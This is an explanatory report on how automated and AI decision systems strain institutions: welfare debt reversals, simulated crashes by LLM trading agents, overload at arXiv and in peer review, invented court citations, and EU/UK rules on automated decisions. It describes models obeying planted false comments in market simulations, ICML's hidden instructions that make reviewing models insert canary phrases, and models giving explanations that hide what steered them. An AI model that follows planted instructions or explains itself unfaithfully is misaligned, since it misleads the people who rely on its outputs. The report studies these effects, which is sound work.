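When every decision rests on the same rule, one court ruling can undo them all, whereas overturning one officer's decision usually leaves other officers' decisions in place. In November 2019 the Australian government conceded a case brought by Deanna Amato, and the Federal Court declared that averaged income couldn't establish her debt. Within months the government had decided to refund or cancel the debts of more than 400,000 people. Such mass reversals are a form of institutional instability, because an agency can lose years of work and the money it collected all at once.

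An agency's average error rate doesn't show whether its errors will occur together. Suppose an agency makes 433,000 decisions, each with a 5% chance of being unlawful. On average, it will have to reverse 21,650. If officers err independently, the actual number will almost always be within a few hundred of that, and the agency can budget for it. If a single rule with a 5% chance of being unlawful decides every case, the average is the same, but the agency will have to reverse either all 433,000 decisions or none.

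This also gives officials a reason to delay, because each week of operation adds decisions they would have to reverse if they admitted the fault. The Australian department's habit of settling individual tribunal cases while ignoring the tribunal's reasoning is consistent with this incentive. It could do so quietly because the tribunal didn't publish its first-level decisions. The delay made the eventual reversal larger. The royal commission concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at the beginning of 2017, almost three years before it did.

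Harm from a single faulty rule can be easier to undo than harm with several causes. Australia could identify the averaged debts in its records and refund them without asking each person to prove anything. In the Netherlands, risk scores, group investigations, harsh recovery rules and individual officials' choices all harmed families, so the country has had to reconstruct tens of thousands of histories by hand. Australia now faces the same difficulty with the consequences of its debts. Refunding wrong payments took months, but assessing who lost a job, a home or their health because of the debts will take until 2028.

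South Africa may yet have a mass reversal of the opposite kind. If the appeal fails, the agency will have to accept many people it now refuses, and perhaps reconsider past refusals. Australia and Michigan could return money they had collected, but South Africa would have to find money it never set aside for the payments it withheld.

### Why these cases can't give a failure rate

Governments set up inquiries into systems that appear to have failed, so inquiries alone can't show how often automated systems fail. Suppose a country runs 1,000 automated systems and four of them lead to inquiries. If every serious failure leads to an inquiry, the serious failure rate is 0.4%. If only one serious failure in fifty does, the rate is 20%.

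Inquiries also tend to examine the failures that people complain about. People who receive a false demand for thousands of dollars complain, find lawyers and talk to journalists. People who are wrongly refused may never learn why, and people who are overpaid have little reason to object. A collection of scandals will therefore contain too many large, harsh errors and too few small or generous ones. It also can't show whether automated systems fail more often than manual ones, because nobody has examined a comparable set of manual systems.

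The same problem affects lessons drawn from what the cases have in common. Officials ignored warnings in all four, but officials may also set aside complaints and legal doubts about systems that work well. Finding out whether ignored warnings predict failure would require knowing how often officials ignore them when nothing goes wrong.

Estimating a failure rate would require a full list of the systems in use and a random sample of decisions from each, re-examined by people who don't know the original result. The UK has a partial list in its register of algorithmic tools, and the random sample in its checks on benefit advances shows that the second step is possible. No government is known to have done both across all its systems.

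## Evidence on instability in markets and shared infrastructure

The welfare agencies had months or years in which someone could have stopped the wrong decisions. In a financial market, a fall in prices can become a crash within minutes, because traders who sell in response push prices down further.

### How a fall becomes a crash

Suppose bad news lowers a share price by 2%, and many traders use programs that sell when prices fall. If each percentage point of decline sets off sales that lower the price by another k points, the total fall is

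2% / (1 − k)

The total fall is 4% if k is 0.5 and 20% if k is 0.9. If k is 1 or more, the fall continues until the programs have nothing left to sell or new buyers arrive. The same equation applies to the lender whose interest rates cause defaults, with k in place of ε.

The size of k depends on how many traders react to the same signal, how much each sells and how far each sale moves the price. If 100 programs each sell 100 shares for every point of decline, and it takes 20,000 shares to lower the price by a point, k is 0.5. If half the buyers then withdraw because the market looks dangerous, it takes only 10,000 shares to lower the price by a point, and k rises to 1. Speed matters too, because buyers who could absorb these sales over a day may not turn up within a minute.

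In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, long before language models could trade, US share prices fell by about 9% and recovered within the hour. US regulators traced the crash to a fund's automated program for selling about $4.1 billion of futures. The program followed a fixed rule that set its selling pace by trading volume, regardless of price. Other programs passed the futures rapidly back and forth, which raised the volume and made the fund's program sell even faster, while buyers withdrew.

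Traders can also sell at the same time without sharing any software. After war broke out in the Middle East in early 2026, hedge funds with similar positions in UK government bonds cut their net borrowing against those bonds by 21%, or £19 billion. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) notes that this amplified price moves, although the market kept functioning. AI therefore adds to the danger only if it makes traders act more alike or faster than they already do.

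### When similar traders steady a market

Traders acting alike can also help a market. If a share is worth $120 but trades at $100, the price reaches $120 sooner when they all buy.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, simulated 100 rounds of trading in a single share. Its true value rose from $100 to $120 a third of the way through and fell to $90 after two thirds. Language models traded alongside "noise traders", which buy and sell at random. Each run used copies of one model, and each copy received recent prices, its own holdings and an imperfect estimate of the share's value.

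The price stayed closer to the true value as the models' share of the traders grew. With no noise traders left, the average gap between price and value was about $1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, $1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and $2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet was the most capable of the three on general tests but traded the most cautiously. The comparison favored the models, because they received an estimate of the true value and noise traders ignore value.

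The researchers then added eight comments to every round, all claiming that the estimate was 25% to 30% too high. When the true value jumped to $120, a model that believed the comments would put it at $92 to $96 and sell at $100, when it should have bought. Every order had pushed the price in the right direction when the comments were neutral, but with the false comments only 68% of Gemini's orders, 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's did so. The gap between price and value now grew with the models' share of the market, reaching five to seven times its size in a market of noise traders alone.

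Correlation becomes harmful when traders share an error. Ross and colleagues split each order into a response to the gap between price and value, and a remainder. As with employers' errors, adding traders averages out the remainders only to the extent that they are independent. When seven models responded to 64 market situations, about half of a single model's variance would have remained however many traders were added, so averaging across any number of such models reduces variance at most about as much as averaging across two independent ones.

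The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. More capable models did have more strongly correlated remainders, and whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. But seven models give only 21 pairs, and each model appears in six of them. The remainders also include sensible reactions to price trends or analysts' views, so they aren't all errors. The market simulations compared only three models and didn't isolate the effect of higher correlation. The false comments also included an instruction to trade on the lower estimate, so the experiment partly measured whether the models followed instructions.

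### How many agents it takes

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, looked for the number of agents at which similar decisions cause a crash. They first tested three models (DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna) on 108 market situations, running each situation three times. The model held 300 shares and could buy, sell or hold. Half the situations included an unsourced headline saying the company was under investigation over its accounts. With the headline, DeepSeek and Gemini always sold and Luna sold 77% of the time, nearly always the whole holding. Without the headline, Luna never traded, while DeepSeek usually sold after a steep fall if it was already losing money.

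The researchers then built populations of agents that followed these measured decisions and simulated an hour of trading in a share worth $100. Each agent decided once every four minutes, at staggered times. Other traders, who knew the share's value, bought 80 shares a second for every dollar the price was below that value. Wang and Saxena counted any fall of at least 5% as a flash crash.

When DeepSeek made the decisions, the fake headline caused a crash in 2% of runs with 100 agents, 30% with 150, 92% with 200 and all runs with 300 or more. The other two models gave similar results. The price usually recovered within minutes, but in runs with 400 agents, the investors who owned the agents lost about 5% of their holdings.

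The pace of selling explains part of this. Under steady selling, the price falls until buyers absorb the sales, so in this market 200 shares a second lower the price by 200/80, or $2.50. Two hundred agents that each sell 300 shares within four minutes sell about 250 shares a second, enough to lower the price by only about $3. The rest comes from sales arriving unevenly. Several agents can sell their whole holdings within seconds of each other, and in the simulation each sale moves the price more when prices are volatile. When each agent split its sale into four orders, 200 agents no longer caused a crash in any run.

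Even without false news, an ordinary large sale that would otherwise have lowered the price by 2.6% became a flash crash in 94% of runs with 300 DeepSeek agents, because the agents sold as their losses grew. In a simulated crash the size of the 2010 flash crash, 400 DeepSeek agents deepened the fall from 9.2% to 17.3%. Luna agents made neither event worse because they didn't respond to price changes.

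The threshold of 100 to 300 agents applies only to a thinly traded share. In a market five times as deep, it took about 1,500 agents to cause a crash. That is 1% of the 150,000 accounts with trading agents that the US broker Robinhood had reported by September 2026, but those 1,500 would all have to trade the same share on the same model's decisions. The number needed also depends on timing. When agents decided at their own intervals of one to ten minutes, 400 of them caused a crash in 13% of runs and 600 in 97%. Mixing the three models did little to prevent a crash after the headline, because all three sold in response to it.

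Any 400 investors who sold everything within four minutes would crash this market, whether or not they used AI. The study's new finding is how readily the models sell, but it didn't measure how people would respond to the same headline.

It also shows how easily a test can make a model look better than it is. In 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report explosions at the White House that had injured Barack Obama, and share prices briefly dropped. Gemini sold in 28% of cases when it saw the original message, but in 96% when the researchers replaced Obama's name with "the President". When Gemini declined to sell on the original message, most of its replies mentioned the 2013 hack or called the message a hoax, so it probably recognized the event from its training data, which would not include a new hoax.

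### Ten forecasters worth 1.4

Wang and Saxena also cite a finding from *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) that ten AI forecasters in a prediction market are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. In a prediction market, people bet on what will happen, and the prices reflect what they collectively expect. The ten forecasters were copies of one small model, Llama 3.1 8B. They bet on which of two answers to a general-knowledge question was true, not on future events, and the questions were designed around common misconceptions. Their errors had a correlation of 0.70, which gives 10/(1 + 9 × 0.70), or about 1.4.

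The market of copies was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single copy at 70.2%. The correlation was lower, at 0.40, among models from four different families, which would make ten forecasters equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Training on people's preferences between answers, a common part of post-training, raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in one 8-billion-parameter model.

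The 1.4 figure therefore applies to copies of one small model answering trick questions, not to financial firms with different models and data. The 0.77 correlation between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini is more relevant because it comes from real forecasts by different companies' models.

### Herding and acting alike

Experiments at the US Federal Reserve seem to point the other way. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated classic herding studies, using language models in place of people. Participants in these studies trade one after another, each with a private clue about an asset's value and a view of what earlier participants did. Herding means ignoring one's own clue to follow the others.

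*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) reports that AI models herded less than people. The models followed their own clue 61% to 97% of the time, compared with 46% to 51% for the financial professionals in the original experiment. Cascades, in which participants copy one another regardless of their clues, accounted for at most 9% of the models' decisions and about 20% of the professionals'. When the researchers told the models to maximise profit, they began to follow others when this was profitable, though they still passed up most such opportunities. They also made more unprofitable cascade trades. A firm that tunes its agents for profit could therefore lose some of the benefit of reduced herding.

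These results are compatible with the simulated crashes. Hansen and Lee's agents had different clues, so they acted differently when they followed their own information. Wang and Saxena's agents all read the same headline, and agents that rely on their own information will sell together if that information is identical. Less herding should mean fewer bubbles driven by imitation, but it doesn't protect against a false report that reaches everyone.

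Experiments on market bubbles give mixed results. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), models kept prices near fair value and produced fewer booms and busts than people, although the models' final results were more alike than people's. In *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), models expected price trends to continue and showed the disposition effect, a common human habit of selling winning investments too early and holding losing ones too long.

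Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, help explain the disagreement by testing 15 models in the same market. Six agents forecast the price of an asset worth 60 over 50 periods, and their forecasts determined the price:

price = (average forecast + 3) / 1.05

If everyone forecasts 60, the price is 60, and if everyone forecasts 100, it is 98, so forecasts are almost self-fulfilling. The feedback strength is 1/1.05, or about 0.95, which is close to the point of instability.

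Some of the most advanced models settled on 60, while others produced bubbles much as people do. The same mixed group could stay calm in one run and form repeated bubbles in the next. Advanced models that focused on value when trading with models of the same kind began to follow trends when others did. This could earn them more but also make prices more volatile. A firm that tests its agent alone may therefore learn little about how it will trade among others.

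### What the simulated markets leave out

None of the crash simulations included human traders. The simulations can show that language models could cause a crash, but not that they would make markets less stable than the people or older programs they replace. Hansen and Lee did compare models with people, but in a setting that can't produce a crash.

The simulations also differ in how the number of traders affects the price. In Ross and colleagues' market, the price responds to the average order, so doubling the number of traders changes little and no threshold can appear. Wang and Saxena added agents to a market of fixed depth, where enough simultaneous sellers will always cause a crash. Real markets that attract more traders usually attract more buyers too.

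The simulation leaves out some things that would make real crashes milder. A company can deny a false report within minutes, and an agent with access to the web can look for confirmation. Professional traders usually split large orders, and some would learn to buy when the agents sold too much. Other omissions would make real crashes worse. The simulated investors had no loans, whereas lenders can force real investors who have borrowed to sell as prices fall. With only one share in the market, losses couldn't spread to others. The traders who bought below value never ran out of money or doubted what the share was worth, which made recovery too easy. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* also points out that no experiment has tested its key assumption, that agents become more closely coupled when markets are under stress.

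### What supervisors have seen

In March 2026, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee found little evidence that firms had adopted advanced AI in a way that posed systemic risk. Few firms used it for core decisions such as lending, underwriting or trading, mainly because firms thought its unpredictability outweighed the gains. The committee expected the risk to rise, possibly quickly, as firms planned to use AI more widely. In July, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) reported that trading firms were using more autonomous systems mostly for research, coding and surveillance.

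The committee's finding covers advanced AI, such as generative models and agents, but not the simpler algorithms that already do much of the trading. It is also based mainly on what financial firms do, while the Robinhood accounts belong to individual investors, whose agents may be less closely supervised than a bank's.

Two Bank of England officials have since warned about what trading agents could do, though neither described an event that had already happened. Deputy Governor Sarah Breeden said in June that agents could amplify volatility if they reacted in unison (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*). In November, Jonathan Hall, a member of the committee, said that agents might also collude and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

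In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026) told Parliament's Treasury Committee that the Bank of England was also working with other countries' authorities to simulate when trading agents herd and make a crisis worse. One possible remedy is to change the goals that firms give their agents. In June the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, launched a related project with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. According to BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), the project will let central banks watch language models manage portfolios in a simulated market. The plans include comparing the models with rule-based traders and studying how the models behave under stress, which would fill two of the gaps in the existing research.

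Supervisors would find it hard to spot the same behaviour in a real market. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Agent Observability in Finance* that existing records show what an agent ordered but not why. If hundreds of accounts sold at once, those records alone wouldn't show whether the accounts used the same model or had read the same news.

Reuters reported in November 2026 that US banks were tightening their own controls on AI agents. The banks have little official guidance, because the advice on managing models that US regulators issued in April leaves out generative and agentic AI, as Ren and colleagues note. Wang and Saxena cite a survey by Wolters Kluwer, a company that sells compliance software, in which 72% of US banks lacked either a way to shut off an AI model or a procedure for reporting its failures. While banks restrict agents, the absence of a crash is weak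 evidence of how the agents would behave with more freedom.

### The outages of November 2026

AI can also strain institutions without making any of their decisions. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration led to the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or caused by a cyberattack, according to the Associated Press's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...* (November 2026). Microsoft said that AI had not caused its outage.

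The connection with AI is indirect. AI has become very good at finding security flaws in software, so organisations are rushing to install patches before attackers can use the flaws, and a rushed patch can itself break a system. The US director of national intelligence blamed such patches for the NSA's outage. The Bank of England had warned in July that more frequent patching could disrupt financial firms that manage the changes badly, and that firms might have to install some patches before testing them properly.

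Rushing software repairs can cause more outages. If an organisation installs 1,000 repairs a year and one in 1,000 causes an outage, it can expect one outage a year. If it has to install three times as many, and having time for only half the usual checks doubles the failure rate, it can expect six. When many organisations use the same software, one faulty update can affect them all. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world, with no attacker involved.

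But several major outages in one week don't prove a common cause. If major outages happened independently and averaged two a week, about 5% of weeks, or two to three a year, would have five or more by chance. Of the November outages, only the NSA's has an official explanation that involves repairs to flaws found by AI. None is known to have begun with a model acting unsupervised, so they are evidence of strain on shared infrastructure rather than failures of unsupervised deployment. To find out how many of the outages came from hurried repairs, investigators would need records of what each organisation changed just before its systems failed.

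## Records of institutions overloaded by unchecked AI writing

Models that an institution doesn't run can also destabilise it. People outside the institution can use them to write papers, legal filings or job applications faster than its staff can read, often without checking the text. The institution then has to let its queue grow, read less carefully, limit what people may send or automate the reading.

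Even a small excess of submissions over what reviewers can check causes growing delays. Suppose volunteers can check 38,000 papers a month and 40,000 arrive. The backlog grows by 2,000 a month, so after six months a new paper has 12,000 others ahead of it and waits about nine and a half days. This happens even if the extra papers are as good as the rest.

### arXiv's monthly cap

arXiv is a website where researchers post papers before journals have reviewed them. Volunteer moderators check that each submission is proper research of interest to its field, but they don't review it in depth. arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. The last of these months also produced almost 9,000 support tickets. The first doubling took eight years and the second took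 two. At the earlier growth rate of about 10% a year, September 2026 would have brought about 24,700 papers, so some 15,600 came on top of the old trend.

On 1 October arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers a month, with no more than three under consideration at once. Boboris explains that the time needed to write a paper used to be a practical limit, and moderators had to restrain only the few people who far exceeded it. AI removed that limit, and the cap is a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said in a statement quoted by Gault (2026) that a fairly small proportion of authors were sending many poor papers, which could delay other people's work by days or weeks. arXiv also complained of "thin papers of narrow scope", single studies split into several papers, and dense papers written by AI.

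arXiv had already set narrower limits over the previous year. Gault reports that it had stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science, required new authors to get an endorsement from an existing one, and announced one-year bans for people who submitted careless AI-generated work.

*Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that arXiv submissions still rose to a record 42,152 in October. October is a day longer than September, so the daily rate rose by only about 1%. The cap may have prevented a larger rise, but one month of data is too little to tell. If arXiv enforced the cap fully, the October papers came from at least 21,076 different submitters. Either the growth is broad, or prolific authors have begun to submit through colleagues.

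Submissions to arXiv's AI category grew more than sixfold in two years, according to Avasthi (2026), a critic of the cap, but such counts don't show how many of the papers AI wrote. Researchers in that field probably use AI heavily, but the field has also attracted a great deal of money and many new researchers. AI speeds up coding and data analysis too, so some of the extra papers report extra research.

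### Who the cap burdens

The cap applies only to the person who submits a paper, not to the co-authors. Avasthi points out that a paper mill, a business that produces papers for sale, can therefore rotate its submitters. The astrophysics blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to do the same. Avasthi worries about the cap's effect on small labs with three finished papers and on students posting thesis chapters. A small lab can also ask a co-author to submit, so the cap probably restricts people who write alone the most. Rejected papers also count towards the limit, so one mistaken rejection can use up half of an author's monthly allowance.

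Avasthi would rather have arXiv restrict the few authors who cause the strain and use AI to check whether a paper's data support its claims. She also objects that the cap ties the pace of published science to how much time volunteers have, when people working with AI can now do legitimate research much faster. (She discloses that Claude organised her post from her notes.) An advantage of the cap is that nobody has to decide who used AI, which software often gets wrong when a person and a model have both worked on a text.

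### Reviews written by models

Machine learning conferences have grown even faster than arXiv. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) received 6,538 papers in 2023 and 24,661 in 2026. It accepted 6,552 of the 2026 papers, more than it had received three years earlier. To find enough reviewers, it required qualified authors to review other submissions.

Some reviewers use AI to keep up. In 2026 ICML banned language models for some reviewers and let others use them to understand papers and polish their own text, but not to judge the work. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, report three measures of AI use under the ban:

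| Method | Result under the ban | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions in the papers | About 1.5% of some 53,000 reviews flagged | Misses reviewers who didn't upload the file or who rewrote the output |
| Anonymous survey | 22.5% of reviewers admitted using a model | Only about 7% of those eligible answered |
| Pangram, a commercial detector | About 48% of reviews at least partly AI-written | Can mistake polishing for writing |

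The hidden instructions told any model that read the paper to include in its output two phrases drawn at random from about 170,000. Staff then checked by hand each review that contained both. The chance of even one false match across all the reviews was about 1 in 10,000. ICML caught 398 reviewers who had broken the ban, and rejected 497 of the papers they had written.

Detectors that judge writing style are less reliable. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, tested five of them on 50,156 reviews. The human-written reviews dated from 2017 or earlier, before chatbots could have helped write them. Pangram recognised 98.3% of the fully AI-generated reviews and flagged none of the human ones. But when a model had only polished a human review, Pangram labelled it as AI-written in 3.1% of cases. GPTZero, another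 commercial detector, did so in 3.4% of cases and also flagged 1% of the untouched human reviews. *SnapJudge* (2026), which presents a newer detector, reports no false alarms on human reviews but frequent ones on polished reviews. At a conference with 75,000 reviews, all of them polished, an error rate of 3% would lead to 2,250 false accusations.

These errors matter less for estimates of overall use. In *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, Emi (2025) applied Pangram's own detector to reviews from another large conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations, and classed 15,899 of them (21%) as fully AI-generated. Saha and colleagues warn that the figure probably includes reviews that people partly wrote. Models had edited or partly written another 39%, according to *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026). Even if people wrote all of these and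 used AI only to polish them, an error rate of 3.1% would add only about 1 percentage point to the 21%. A bigger uncertainty is how many reviewers noted their own main points and had a model write them up.

Emi also found that reviews with more AI involvement gave higher scores, and took this as a sign that reviewers were handing over their judgment as well as their writing. The higher scores could also arise if lenient or hurried reviewers are more likely to use AI. ICML's experiment avoids this problem because the researchers assigned the rules at random. Among papers whose authors accepted either rule, ICML accepted 27.0% of those reviewed under the ban and 26.5% of those reviewed under the other rule. When reviewers under different rules assessed the same paper, their average scores differed by 0.002 points on a six-point scale.

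This is good evidence that the choice of rule made little difference, but weaker evidence that AI made none. The ban raised the share of human-written reviews only from 35% to 48%, so if using AI changes a review's score by d points, average scores under the two rules would differ by only about 0.13d. The margin of error on the measured difference was 0.07 points, so AI could still shift individual scores by about half a point in either direction.

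Conferences also use detectors on papers. NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, received 969 submissions to its 2026 track for opinion papers. In 273 of them, Pangram found AI-generated text in every section it examined, though AI didn't necessarily write every sentence. The organisers rejected 178 papers without review for substantial AI use, which reduced the reviewers' load but made decisions about papers depend partly on another automated judgment. In Emi's analysis, papers with more AI text got lower scores on average, so some of the extra volume seems to be of lower quality. This is only a correlation, and it doesn't justify rejecting any particular paper.

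### Invented cases in court filings

Anyone with access to legal records can check whether a case cited in a court filing exists, so courts can spot invented cases without knowing whether AI wrote the filing. In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan fined two lawyers over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, has since kept a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It held about 712 decisions at the end of 2025, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). The total was 1,398 in early May 2026 and had passed 2,000 by November, according to Hicks's *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (2026).

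Of the 50 most recent entries in early May, 28 concerned people representing themselves and 18 lawyers. In 42, the use of AI was only implied. Three of the lawyers had used products sold for legal research. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research in which such tools gave false information 17% to 33% of the time.

A few invented citations got past everyone who should have caught them, so the AI's output was in effect unsupervised. A Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award because the award relied on authorities that didn't exist. Georgia's Supreme Court threw out a trial court's order in a case involving invented citations, and barred the prosecutor from appearing before it for six months.

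A separate count by Law360 Canada shows a similar rise, from 7 Canadian decisions that flagged non-existent cases in 2024 to 80 in 2025, with another 24 in the first ten weeks of 2026. Courts found or presumed that AI was responsible in 82 of the 111, and the cause is less clear in the other 29. Part of the rise may come from judges and opposing lawyers checking citations more often, now that they know what to look for.

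Even 2,000 decisions in three and a half years is a small number compared with the hundreds of thousands of civil cases that US federal courts alone receive each year. Each one still takes time, because the other side and the judge have to search for a case that doesn't exist, and judges have complained that this distracts them from the merits. But the database only records errors, so it can't show whether AI has increased the number of filings or whether courts as a whole are overloaded.

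It also leaves out the filings that AI improved. Most of the people in it represent themselves, often because they can't get a lawyer, as Hicks notes. For some of them, the alternative to a flawed filing was no filing. Judges seem to take this into account. None of the 28 self-represented people in the May entries had a financial penalty listed, compared with half of the 18 lawyers.

### Applications that models write and read

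Jobseekers and employers can both automate recruitment. Suppose an interview is worth $200 to a jobseeker and writing an application takes $10 worth of time. Applying makes sense if the chance of an interview is above 5%. If a chatbot cuts the time to $1 worth, that threshold falls to 0.5%. Employers then receive many more applications, a larger share of them from people with little chance, so they have more reason to screen by machine. If the number of interviews stays the same, each application is less likely to succeed, so applicants send even more.

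This cycle began before AI writing. Employers that used pymetrics received more applications than anyone could read, nearly all of them before ChatGPT existed. Online job boards had already made applying easy, and employers had automated their screening, which brought in the biases measured in such systems.

With language models, the same model may write an application and judge it. In a 2025 experiment, Jiannan Xu, Gujie Li and Jane Yi Jiang had models compare human-written résumés with versions written by AI. The models generally preferred their own writing, even when the researchers controlled for the quality of the content. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, candidates who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist than equally qualified candidates who wrote their own résumés. Simple measures aimed at the models' ability to recognise their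 own writing cut the bias by more than half.

Nobody has measured this advantage among real employers, who may also screen on qualifications or test results that wording doesn't affect. If it exists there too, applicants have a reason to guess which model an employer uses, and those who write their own applications are at a disadvantage for a reason unrelated to the job. If many employers use the same model, these applicants would face that disadvantage with all of them.

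Applications can also become less informative when AI makes them easy to write. Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert studied cover letters on the job marketplace Freelancer.com. Before language models became common, employers there strongly preferred workers who tailored their letters to the job, because tailoring took effort and abler workers put in more of it. Afterwards the preference disappeared. The researchers modeled a market where employers learn nothing from cover letters, and found that employers hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. A cap on applications would give employers less to read but wouldn't by itself make the letters informative again.

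Help with writing can also reveal ability that poor writing hides. Emma Wiles, Zanele Munyikwa and John Horton ran an experiment with nearly half a million jobseekers on an online labour market, giving some of them software that corrected the language of their résumés. Those jobseekers were 8% more likely to find work. Employers were no less satisfied with the people they hired, perhaps because the software corrected what applicants had written and didn't compose applications for them. Some of the gain probably came at the expense of applicants without the software, so it would shrink if everyone had it.

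## Safeguards attached to each decision

Software that refuses a loan or stops a benefit affects a particular person, who is often the first to notice a mistake. Most laws on automated decisions therefore rely on rights that people can use in their own cases. People may have a right to know that software was involved (notice), to learn why it produced the result (reasons), to have someone look at the case (human review) and to get a wrong decision reversed (appeal). These rights work best against errors about one person. They are much less effective against a small bias spread over many people, and they are no help in a market crash because it is over before anyone could complain.

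### Notice and reasons

People who don't know that software rejected them have little reason to ask for a review. According to *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, people often don't know when organisations use AI in ways that affect them. UK government departments must now publish details of their algorithmic tools, as the barristers' magazine Counsel notes, but claimants can't learn from a general description that a model picked out their claim. The Department for Work and Pensions doesn't tell the officials who check requests for Universal Credit advances which requests the model referred, so those officials couldn't tell claimants either.

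Notice by itself doesn't correct anything. It can even do harm if the agency treats silence as an admission, as happened with Robodebt.

Giving people the reasons for a decision helps them challenge it when it rests on a wrong fact. If a lender cites a missed payment in March, an applicant who made that payment can produce the receipt. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of a customer who was refused a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that the company that ran the check must explain in plain terms which personal data it used and how, and that handing over a formula isn't enough. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, a regulator or court must weigh the customer's interest in the explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

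But a true explanation of a decision can still hide bias in the system. Hospitals that used predicted spending to choose patients for extra help could truthfully have told every Black patient they passed over that their predicted costs were too low. That explanation would not have revealed that white patients with the same score were healthier.

Language models can also explain a result with a convincing reason that had nothing to do with it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues steered models towards certain answers, for instance by showing them examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models' explanations systematically failed to mention this influence.

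### When a score counts as the decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has restricted automated decisions since 2018. Article 22 protects people from decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such decisions are allowed only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by a law containing suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

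The word "solely" seems to let a credit agency avoid the rule by saying that it only calculates a score and that the bank decides. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued this after a lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the credit agency that calculated the score would not have to explain it, and the bank, which might have to, generally wouldn't have the information.

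The court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which an organisation can break even if nobody invokes it. This matters at scale because a regulator doesn't have to wait for each person to complain.

The judgment doesn't settle how much reliance on a score is too much. A bank that refuses 99 of every 100 applicants with low scores clearly draws strongly on the score, but a bank that refuses 70 is a harder case. An applicant can't tell from one refusal how heavily the bank relies on the score. Proving this requires the bank's totals, which a regulator can obtain more easily than an applicant.

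Article 22 governs whether software may decide more than how well it decides. However, the court added that a national law authorising automated decisions must require organisations to use appropriate statistical methods, minimise errors and prevent discriminatory effects. These duties could apply directly to a biased model, but someone would have to compare its results between groups to show a breach.

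The European Commission has proposed rewriting Article 22. EDRi, a digital rights group, says in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that the change could make it easier to justify automated decisions by pointing to a contract. An early draft by the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, dropped the change. The governments agreed their position on the wider package of data protection reforms on 21 October 2026, the Council announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that negotiations over the final text come next, so Article 22 could still change.

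### The UK's narrower protection

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten its rules on automated decisions. Article 22C of the UK GDPR, in force since 5 February 2026, applies when an organisation makes a significant decision about someone solely by automated processing of personal data. It requires the organisation to give the person information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The UK now generally permits such decisions if these safeguards are in place, but keeps tighter restrictions on decisions that use sensitive data such as health records.

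Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, points out that the safeguards don't cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, even if AI materially influences the outcome. Suppose an official reads every file but follows an AI's recommendation 95% of the time. A claimant refused this way gets none of the Article 22C safeguards, though a claimant whose file nobody read gets all of them.

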